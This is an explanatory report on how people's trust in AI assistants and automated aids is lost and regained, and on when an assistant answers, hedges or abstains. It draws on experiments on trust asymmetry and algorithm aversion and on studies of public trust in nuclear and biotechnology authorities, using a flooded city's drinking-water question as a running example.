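# How trust in AI assistants is lost and regained, and when they should answer, hedge or abstain in high-stakes situations

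## What do trust, reliance, hedging and abstention mean?

An AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong, and wrong answers often read as smoothly as right ones. Users therefore have to judge how far to depend on the assistant, and developers have to decide when it should answer outright, express uncertainty or give no answer. Psychologists and engineers studied how people depend on autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. Computer scientists, mostly separately, studied programs that may decline to answer. Each group developed its own vocabulary, and a few words, especially "calibration", mean different things in each field.

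Suppose a river floods a small city overnight, and at nine in the morning a resident asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe to drink. The newest information the assistant can find is the water utility's seven o'clock notice that the treatment plant is working normally and the water is safe. The notice may still be true, but the river has kept rising, and floodwater may have reached a pump since then without the utility knowing yet. If the assistant says the water is safe when it is contaminated, the error is a miss, which means saying there is no danger when there is. If it says the water is unsafe when it is fine, the error is a false alarm.

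### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that a source will be right, or act well, when the person depends on it. The resident brings some trust in the assistant to this exchange, perhaps formed over months of asking about recipes and homework. Reliance is what the resident then does, which may be to drink the water, to ring the utility and check, or to ignore the answer and boil the water anyway. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review from the University of Iowa, that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Under their definition, the person must be uncertain of the outcome and stand to lose something, so trust hardly applies to a question whose answer nobody will use.

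Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also think little of a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a resident with no car, no bottled water and a thirsty child may drink tap water because of an answer they only half believe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among people's motives for relying on a system. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and a log of accepted answers is weak evidence of how much they trust the system.

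Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Older work on automation uses "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same things. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In the flooded city, a resident over-relies on the assistant by drinking contaminated water because it called the water safe, and under-relies on it by disbelieving a correct answer and driving through flooded streets to buy bottled water.

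More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See want designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which they think depends on trust that matches the system's real abilities. Trust should match those abilities on each task as well as on average, since an assistant may give excellent advice about how long to boil water but be unreliable about the state of one pumping station. Trust should also change with circumstances, so a resident who rightly trusted the 7:00 notice at 7:05 should trust it somewhat less at 9:00.

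Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter definition from earlier work, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 will do well overall but does not meet this standard, because they also accept the five wrong answers. The standard is hard for the resident to meet, since they cannot see bacteria in a glass of water. Unless something in the reply separates the good answers from the bad ones, they have little choice but to accept all of them or none. The obvious candidate is how confidently the assistant answers.

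### Confidence and correctness

An answer can be confident or unconfident, and correct or incorrect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) treat confidently incorrect and unconfidently correct answers as failures of calibration. The four combinations for the answer "the tap water is safe" are as follows.

| | The water is safe | The water is contaminated |
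|---|---|---|
| **Confident answer** | Calibrated. The resident drinks, and no harm follows. | Miscalibrated. The resident drinks and may fall ill. |
| **Unconfident answer** | Miscalibrated. The resident loses time looking for water they did not need. | Calibrated. The resident has a reason to check before drinking. |

A confident error can lead the user to accept a false answer, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as disastrous, while a correct answer given without confidence makes the user spend time finding the answer another way. During a flood, that search can also be dangerous if it means going outside.

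In machine learning, calibration usually means the match between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, while Lee and See use it for the match between a person's trust and a machine's abilities. Calibration in the machine-learning sense is a property of many answers together. If an assistant gives ten answers at 70% confidence and seven are right, the ten are well calibrated as a group, even though three are wrong. One wrong answer at 70% therefore doesn't show that the assistant is miscalibrated, although the person who acted on that answer may well feel misled.

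An assistant that is right seven times in ten and says it is "70% sure" of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the resident no help in deciding which answers to check. To help with that, its confidence must also tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Hedges, abstentions and refusals

When an assistant is unsure whether tap water is safe to drink, it has more options than yes and no. It can hedge, which means giving an answer and saying how uncertain it is: "It's probably safe. The utility said so at seven, but I have found nothing newer and the river is still rising." It can abstain, which means declining to answer, with or without pointing to another source: "I don't know whether your water is safe now. The utility's emergency line will have the latest." Or it can refuse on policy grounds: "I can't advise on drinking water during emergencies."

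An abstention and a policy refusal both leave the resident without an answer, and researchers often group them together. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer and gives three possible grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with safety or other human values. That breadth suits a survey of techniques, but research on trust needs to distinguish lack of knowledge from policy. An abstention for lack of knowledge should end when better information arrives, so the assistant would answer once a new notice appeared at five past nine. A policy refusal would remain, because it depends on the topic rather than on how likely the assistant was to be right. The resident therefore learns nothing about the water from a policy refusal, though developers may have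 sound reasons for the policy.

Benchmarks also draw the line between a hedge and an abstention in different places. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts hedged guesses such as "Most likely red" as answers in its 2025 grading instructions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, counts "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. A reply like "I am not sure, but most likely it is safe" could therefore be graded as either an answer or an abstention. In this report, a reply that commits to an answer counts as a hedge, however many doubts it includes, because the resident can act on it.

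### Coverage and selective risk

When an assistant may abstain, describing its performance takes two numbers instead of a single accuracy figure. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For N questions with C correct answers and E errors, Terven and colleagues write coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E).

Suppose the resident asks ten questions during the flood. The assistant answers eight and abstains on two. Six of its answers are right and two are wrong, so its coverage is 8/10, or 80%, and its selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. A more cautious version answers only five of the ten and gets four right, so its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 20%. The resident gets one fewer wrong answer from the cautious version, but also two fewer right answers.

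Whether caution lowers selective risk depends on which answers the assistant withholds. If it had dropped three of the six right answers and kept both wrong ones, it would still have answered five questions, but its selective risk would have risen to 2/5, or 40%. An assistant that abstains on every question makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. Reporting either coverage or selective risk alone can make a system look better than it is.

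Both numbers also give equal weight to every question and to both kinds of error. In a flood, a wrong answer about the water is more serious than one about the school's opening time, and a miss is more serious than a false alarm.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

The first feature of a high-stakes information setting is that people act on the answer. *CERC* (2018), the crisis communication manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says that people in an emergency must make decisions quickly and with incomplete information, and that those decisions may be irreversible. One of its examples is "Do I need to treat my drinking water?" The details of the answer matter too. American officials issue three kinds of tap-water advisory, which tell people to boil the water, not to drink it, or not to use it at all. Boiling kills germs, but CDC's *Drinking Water Advisories*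 warns that it does not make chemically contaminated water safe. If an assistant advises boiling after a chemical spill, its answer may sound cautious but could still lead to someone being poisoned.

In such a setting, the facts can also change by the hour. In September 2026, flooding washed mud into a pump house in Tremonton, Utah, and on a Sunday the city asked residents to boil their water. *Tremonton boil water advisory lifted* (Camarena, 2026) reported that the city announced the end of the advisory at 12:53 the next morning, after eight samples came back clean. An assistant that repeated Sunday's advice at breakfast on Monday would have raised a false alarm, even though the advice came from an official source. Outdated information can also make unsafe water seem safe. New York gives a water supplier up to 24 hours after learning of a hazard to issue a notice (New York State Department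 of Health, *Boil Water Notices*, 2023), so the absence of a warning on the utility's website is only weak evidence that the water is safe.

The resident cannot test the water at the sink, and even a laboratory needs time. When Asheville, North Carolina, was restoring its supply after Hurricane Helene in 2024, samples had to incubate for 18 hours before staff could read them, according to Boyle's *Asheville Potable Water is Back, City Boil Water Notice Lifted*. Customers had by then gone 54 days without drinkable tap water. New York normally requires clean samples from two consecutive days before a supplier may lift a boil-water notice. The resident therefore has to decide before the results are in and may never learn whether the assistant was right, which makes it hard to adjust trust sensibly afterwards.

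Finally, silence can also do harm. CDC lists the late release of information among the pitfalls of crisis communication, and its manual warns that people may start to speculate when there are gaps. Its first two principles, "be first" and "be right", can conflict when only some of the facts are known. Silence does less harm when people have a safe default. CDC's *Use Safe Water During an Emergency* offers one, telling people not to drink or use water they think might be unsafe. But this default assumes they have another source of water, and a resident without one still needs an answer.

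The flood is a hard case because it meets all of these conditions, which do not always occur together. A wrong answer about a drug dose can be just as dangerous, but the right dose does not usually change within a few hours.

### Should an assistant answer less?

Many researchers suspect that one error lowers trust more than one success raises it, a pattern called trust asymmetry. If they are right, developers seem to have a reason to raise the assistant's answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining.

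In the ten-question example, suppose each right answer adds one unit of trust and each error removes one. The assistant with six right answers and two wrong ones gains four units, and the cautious version with four right and one wrong gains three. If each error instead removes three units, the first assistant gains nothing and the cautious one gains one. The cautious version comes out ahead whenever an error removes more than two units. These weights are invented, and the calculation assumes that abstaining loses no trust, although a resident who hears "I don't know" five times may trust the assistant less. It also treats trust as the thing to maximise, but one of the two right answers that the cautious version withheld might have been the one about the water, and some users may already trust the assistant too much. Still, the decision clearly depends on how much more trust an error removes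 than a right answer adds, which experimenters can measure.

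## How fast do people lose trust in an automated aid, and how slowly does it return?

Research on how trust changes from moment to moment goes back to a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants did 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray then modelled trust after each trial using trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. In such a model, trust depends partly on its earlier level, so one fault can keep it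 low for several trials after the pump is working again.

In 2012, Manzey and colleagues found the same pattern in a different simulator, where participants had 20 good experiences with an automated aid and one or two bad ones. Failures in both experiments were so rare that each must have surprised participants, and surprise alone might explain how far trust fell. Yang and colleagues therefore tested aids that failed often.

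### What one success adds and one failure removes

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, spent four minutes writing about famous people to blur their memories, and then took 40 recognition trials. In each trial they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. A decision aid then recommended the left or right picture, and they could change their choice. The screen showed whether their final answer was correct, which, with only two options, also revealed whether the aid had been right. Finally, they marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so the worst version failed in 12 of the 40 trials. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes but not how often.

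Yang and colleagues sorted the trials by whether the person's first answer, the aid's advice and the person's final answer were each right. Six combinations occurred often enough to analyse.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
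| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest measure of trust asymmetry here compares rows that differ only in whether the aid's advice was right. When the person was wrong both before and after the advice, trust fell 4.2 points after a failure by the aid and rose 1.6 after a success, a ratio of about 2.6. When the person was right both times, trust fell 3.7 points and rose 1.2, a ratio of about 3.1. Both ratios are above two, the level above which the cautious assistant did better in the earlier ten-question example.

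If every success added 1.6 points and every failure removed 4.2, trust would hold roughly steady for an aid that was right 72% of the time, or 76% with the other pair of figures. Real trust doesn't move in such even steps, since someone already near 100 has little room to rise, but the final ratings are consistent with these estimates. Average trust after the last trial was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. People can therefore lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success and still trust better aids more, at least when they see the result of every trial.

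The table also shows that the same mistake by the aid reduced trust by different amounts depending on what happened to the person. Trust fell by 3.7 points when someone started with the right answer and kept it despite bad advice, and by 5.0 when they gave it up because of the advice. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In the flooded city, a resident who boiled the water anyway would forgive a false "it's safe" more easily than one who drank it unboiled and fell ill. But outcome bias may not be the whole explanation. People who gave up a right answer on the aid's advice probably trusted it more at that moment than people who ignored it, and so had more trust to lose.

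The change in trust also depended on whether the person's own first answer was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the first answer was wrong, but by only 1.2 when it was right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the first answer was right and by 4.2 when it was wrong, although that difference was only marginally significant. An assistant therefore gains the least trust by telling people what they already know, and probably loses the most by being wrong about it. The resident at the tap cannot judge the water unaided, so a correct answer might raise trust more than usual, but only if the resident eventually learns that it was correct.

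### A run of confident errors

The aid in the picture experiment gave only recommendations, while an AI assistant also conveys a confidence level. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested what happens when that confidence is misleading. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises because some participants in trials with real trivia had looked up the answers.

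The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its behaviour exactly. On ordinary items, it was right 70% of the time. It stated 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw 60 ordinary items. Another group saw 10, then five wrong answers stated with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary items. This second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged the AI correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%.

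In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors from none to nine. The second column below shows the estimated drop in bets after the errors, and the last shows participants' average winnings per item from the nineteenth item on.

| Confident errors | Drop in bet (cents) | Average bet, items up to 40 | Average bet, items after 40 | Correct judgements, items up to 40 | Correct judgements, items after 40 | Winnings per item (cents) |
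|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single confident error had no clear effect. The estimated drop in bets, half a cent, could be due to chance, which should temper the common claim that one mistake is enough to break trust. Three errors clearly lowered bets and five lowered them more, but seven or nine did not lower them further. After nine errors, participants largely relearned when the AI was right but still bet cautiously. They judged 72% of the items up to number 40 correctly and 84% of the later ones, while their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

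A bet measures trust imperfectly. Participants could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so a low bet shows that someone is unsure how to interpret the system, which is slightly different from expecting it to fail. But trust in an assistant that states its confidence depends largely on whether people can interpret it.

Another group saw five right answers stated with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets also fell, but by less than after confident errors. Their winnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per item after these answers, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. People who cannot tell which doubts to take seriously make worse decisions, so a developer who measures only trust would underestimate the harm of hedging on right answers.

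Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on that topic fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. If people react the same way to assistants, a confident mistake about a school's opening time could make them trust a correct warning about the water less, though a mistake about water would reduce that trust more.

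### Do people forgive a person sooner than a machine?

None of these experiments compared the aid with a human who made the same mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies that did. In the largest, 1,036 people estimated how each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They were first randomly assigned to see a statistical model make ten practice forecasts, make ten themselves, do both, or skip the practice. They then chose whether the model's forecast or their own would determine their bonus. The model missed by about four ranks on average and the participants by about eight, so the model was the better choice.

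*Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data from that study, reports that 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model at work (57%) chose it, compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Watching the model moved about one person in seven away from it, though a large minority still chose it. Seeing their own, larger errors did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues called the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion" and concluded that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistakes.

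The result held up in one direct repeat. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the study of 1,036 people to repeat a smaller one because some of their similar earlier studies had given weaker results. But the design cannot isolate the effect of seeing an error. People who watched the model saw its successes and errors together, and may simply have learned that it was less accurate than they had imagined. The studies also did not follow anyone long enough to see whether confidence came back.

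Later work has found that the gap between humans and machines depends heavily on the setting. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would later fail to graduate. When participants had read that human officers usually did the job, they rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.0 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the same mistake by the officer at 4.2. When they had read that algorithms usually did it, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6. Most of the narrowing came from participants judging the officer more harshly. If this holds outside a written scenario, the gap should shrink as people get used to machines, without people becoming any more tolerant of the machines' errors.

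Seeing an AI improve also seems to help people trust it. In experiments with 905 people, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, 2025) found that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time. Experiments that show only a system's latest performance would not detect this effect.

*Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion was stronger toward robots and in areas such as public safety. Another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, according to a summary by MIT Sloan (2025). Both concern attitudes to AI in general, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single error. But they make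 it unlikely that a fixed dislike of machines explains why people lose trust after errors.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), the experiment closest to the flooded city, found that people penalised an algorithm no more than an expert for the same bad forecast. Participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation who had to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds they forecast the river's level, saw a forecast attributed to either "an algorithm" or "an expert", and could then revise their own. Both groups saw the same forecasts. The first was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, while the other nine were good.

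Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. From the first round to the second, this changed about equally for the algorithm and the expert. From the second round to the tenth, it rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm, a large difference given the overall average of 0.36. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 87 participants, and the researchers concede that a larger sample might have revealed a difference straight after the error. The screen also displayed the forecasts' average past error, which may have helped people to see the first failure as an outlier. Still, the result goes against the idea that once a machine has failed, people will always rely on it less than on a human.

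### Early errors and late errors

Leffrang and colleagues put the bad forecast first and left nine rounds for recovery. If it had come last, final trust might have been much lower. Freel, Pias and colleagues tested the effect of timing in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025). In their study, 364 people watched an AI screen 14 images for either military security risks or social media content harmful to children. The AI made at most one mistake, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm, either mild or severe.

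Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one, so timing alone made little difference. Timing and severity together made more difference, with trust at 2.72 after a severe mistake at the end and 3.35 after a mild one. This effect was clear only in the military setting, where one false alarm at the end could lower trust even after 13 correct answers. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

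Freel and colleagues attribute the damage from late errors to recency bias, the habit of giving the latest events too much weight, and add that late errors leave less chance of repair. The second explanation may be enough, because late errors would look worse even if people gave every event the same weight. In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, roughly three successes made up for one failure. An AI that fails on the first of 14 images has 13 chances to regain trust before anyone is asked about it, while one that fails on the last has none. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure trust again after more correct answers.

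Freel and colleagues report that earlier robot studies conflict on when an error damages trust most. In one, people lost more trust in a robot that failed at the end of a task than in one that failed at the start or in the middle. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors did more damage at the start. Both findings can be true if a bad start affects how people treat the system from then on. After a severe first error, someone may stop paying attention and miss later successes.

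### Why good performance sometimes fails to restore trust

In an experiment described on the blog of Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, participants worked through 300 trials with an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Their trust fell throughout, even after the aid had become completely reliable. The lab's main explanation is that participants learned early that the advice was no better than their own judgement and stopped checking it. They received no feedback on the aid's performance, so anyone who had stopped checking could not know that it had improved. The post doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the fall, so the result is better taken as an example of trust failing to recover than as a measure of how often this happens.

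When people get feedback, trust can instead grow with use. *The Confidence Equation*, by Kyootai Lee and colleagues, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions, with advice from an AI and feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. From session to session, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy rose. They also came to depend more on the advice, though they rarely adopted it outright and usually settled between their own figure and the AI's. Because they made their first estimates before seeing the advice, part of the convergence reflects learning to rate as the AI did. These studies show how trust grows in ordinary use, which is easier than recovering it after a serious failure.

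Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested the effect of feedback in two experiments. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with predictions from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each prediction. This feedback made people follow the AI's advice more on average, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but also made them more erratic. The share of cases in which someone moved away from the advice rose from 3% to 7%, and the share in which they went beyond it rose from 8% to 21%. When people followed the AI and then found that their own first guess had been better, they relied on the AI much less in the next tasks.

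Feedback therefore seems to speed up both the loss and the recovery of trust, but it does not guarantee recovery. Participants in the betting game saw the result of every item, and their bets still stayed low through some 45 good ones. However, they had seen five confident errors in a row, whereas the sandbag players saw only one failure. People may dismiss a single failure as bad luck but take a run of failures as evidence about the system. This is a conjecture, since no experiment described here varied both the number of failures and the presence of feedback.

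### From the laboratory to everyday use

Nearly all of these results come from short, paid tasks, which are good at showing cause and effect because the experimenter controls how often the aid is right and randomly assigns who sees which errors. When bets fall after five confident errors but don't fall in the control group, the errors are almost certainly the reason. The experiments also agree on the direction of the effect, but its size can't be compared directly across them because they use different measures (points on a line, cents in a bet, ranks on a scale).

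They are much weaker evidence about how long distrust lasts. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average and the picture experiment about half an hour, so "slow recovery" in such studies means that trust had not returned within a few dozen items. Someone who uses an assistant a few times a week may go days between answers, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that such gaps might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

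The second difference is that feedback in the laboratory was instant, whereas the resident in the flood may learn how good the answer was only if someone falls ill. The resident would then notice serious failures but not successes, which could make the asymmetry larger than in the laboratory. If small errors also went unnoticed, trust could instead stay higher than the assistant deserved.

Experiments probably also make trust look easier to regain than it is, because participants are expected to keep using the AI. After five confident errors, they still saw its next 45 answers. A resident who has lost faith in an assistant can stop asking it questions, and then its later correct answers can't restore any trust.

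The stakes also differ. Participants won or lost the same few cents on each bet, whereas the possible gains and losses in the question about tap water are unequal. Freel and colleagues raised the imagined stakes by having participants play military operators, but they tested only false alarms, so their results don't show how people react to a miss.

People can also ignore advice for reasons other than low trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Participants rejected correct advice 45% of the time in one sample and 44% in the other. This is under-reliance, but its cause is uncertain, since some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

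Surveys of people who already use assistants avoid some of these problems but have others. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Among the 187 who used such models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, although errors of this kind reliably lowered bets in the laboratory. Another 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

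Some of that half were probably sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. Others may never have noticed a hallucination, since only 68% said they had met one. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations, so the sample is probably better informed than the public. Anyone who had stopped using language models because of errors would be missing from the 187. Some of the reported losses seem to have happened during the survey, when respondents who hadn't known about hallucinations saw an example. People's memory of how their trust changed is also a weaker measure than ratings taken after every trial.

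About 11% of the survey's respondents said that they adjusted their trust to the situation, a difference that a single rating of trust would not show. One trusted the model completely where a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% where the answer had to be correct. Such a user may lose little everyday trust when an assistant gets recipes wrong, and getting them right may do just as little to make its answer about the water believable.

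## Do news media and public authorities lose trust in the same way?

The participants in those experiments first encountered the machine when the task began, and many learned after every trial whether it had been right. People usually have an opinion of a government agency, an industry or a newspaper long before its latest mistake, and nobody tells them each time it gets something right. Both differences affect how much trust people lose after an error.

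### Forty-five events at a nuclear plant

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Slovic (1993) named trust asymmetry, writing that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake." His evidence came from 103 people who rated how much each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust. Some statements were good news, such as good record keeping, and others were bad news, such as poor record keeping.

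Slovic reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis that averaged every answer on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad events lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good events raised it by 3.07, so a bad event had about one and a half times the effect of a good one. The ratio in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment was larger, between 2.6 and 3.1, although reactions to imagined events are hard to compare with ratings after real ones.

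Individual events varied widely in their effect on trust. Falsified records and drunken employees reduced it the most, while a serious accident that staff brought under control reduced it less than poor record keeping did. Among the good events, giving a local board the power to close the plant raised trust the most. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the managers were honest and careful than about whether anything had gone wrong.

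Slovic thought that bad events affect trust more than good ones partly because they are easier to see. An accident or a lie happens at a definite time, but safe operation does not divide into events, and he asked how many positive events one safe day at a plant represents. Eiser and White drew a related distinction between single events, such as an accident, and policies that cover many occasions, such as careful selection and training of staff. They re-sorted Slovic's statements, then ran a new study with 36 people and a scale from −3 to +3.

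| | Drop in trust after bad news | Rise in trust after good news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's statements, single events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's statements, policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New study, single events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New study, policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

A single bad event had about twice as much effect on trust as a single good one, but there was little or no difference between good and bad policies. An assistant's answer is a single event rather than a policy, and people can overlook a correct answer as easily as a safe day at the plant.

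### What people already believe

Nuclear power had many opponents, and people readily believe bad news about an industry they dislike. Slovic's results might therefore reflect confirmatory bias, the tendency to accept news that fits one's existing opinion, rather than a general tendency to give bad news more weight. Confirmatory bias, unlike the general tendency, should make good news count for more with people who like the industry.

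Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this with 396 people in Britain, using events related to genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Bad events again had a larger effect overall than good ones. But people with clear opinions, for or against, interpreted the events in line with those opinions, which mostly supports confirmatory bias. People with intermediate views still reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, so some asymmetry remained.

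Eiser and White told participants that the same six good and six bad events had happened either in nuclear power or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad events lowered trust more than good events raised it for nuclear power, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals. Messages about food additives showed a similar pattern. Bad news had more effect for colourants, but only among people who already disliked them, while good news had more effect for vitamins.

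Existing distrust also makes recovery harder. Two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), found that people who distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also found bad news more informative than good news. People who distrust an organisation therefore give it less credit for its later successes.

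Prior opinions can also limit how much a real disaster changes people's attitudes. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to new ones, but the change was modest, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. This doesn't fit the idea that trust vanishes instantly, although the accident was in another country and respondents could tell themselves that their own plant was different.

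Trust can also come back quickly. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) used European opinion surveys to track British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. In March 1996 the government announced a possible link between "mad cow" disease and a fatal human brain disease. In 1998 a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and a year later a study suggested that pollen from modified maize could kill monarch butterflies. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, as the asymmetry principle predicts. It then rose to 50% by 2002, even though news broke in May 2000 that British farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified seed.

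Three surveys cannot show why confidence returned. James and Marks attribute the recovery to existing attitudes and knowledge of science, but also note that press coverage became more favourable after 1999 and that none of the feared harms from biotechnology had appeared. People may have regained trust in the authorities because the danger they feared did not appear, rather than because they forgave a proven error. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that public trust always returns more slowly than it fell.

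These results suggest that the same mistake by an AI assistant will reduce some users' trust more than others'. Enthusiasts may excuse it, while opponents may see it as confirming their doubts. If the British result for genetically modified food also applies to AI assistants, the asymmetry should be clearest among people with no settled view, who probably include many new users.

### Misses, false alarms and secrecy

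Slovic's statements combined many kinds of bad news, but an authority that watches for danger can make two opposite errors, missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. Eiser and White suspected that people judge these errors differently. They wrote eight events in which the managers of a nuclear plant judged, rightly or wrongly, whether there was a danger, and then either told the public or kept quiet. Correct warnings are called hits, and correct judgements that there is no danger are called all-clears. In one disclosed false alarm, managers shut the plant down and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. In one disclosed miss, they admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a storage tank, which then leaked poison into the environment.

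Sixty-four people rated how each event would change their trust. Whether the managers had been right made almost no difference: the average change was −0.19 for correct judgements and −0.39 for wrong ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Openness mattered much more, with an average of +0.22 when managers told the public and −0.80 when they did not. So did caution. Judging a situation dangerous changed trust by +0.37 and judging it safe by about −0.96. (The paper prints −1.96, but its other averages rule that figure out.)

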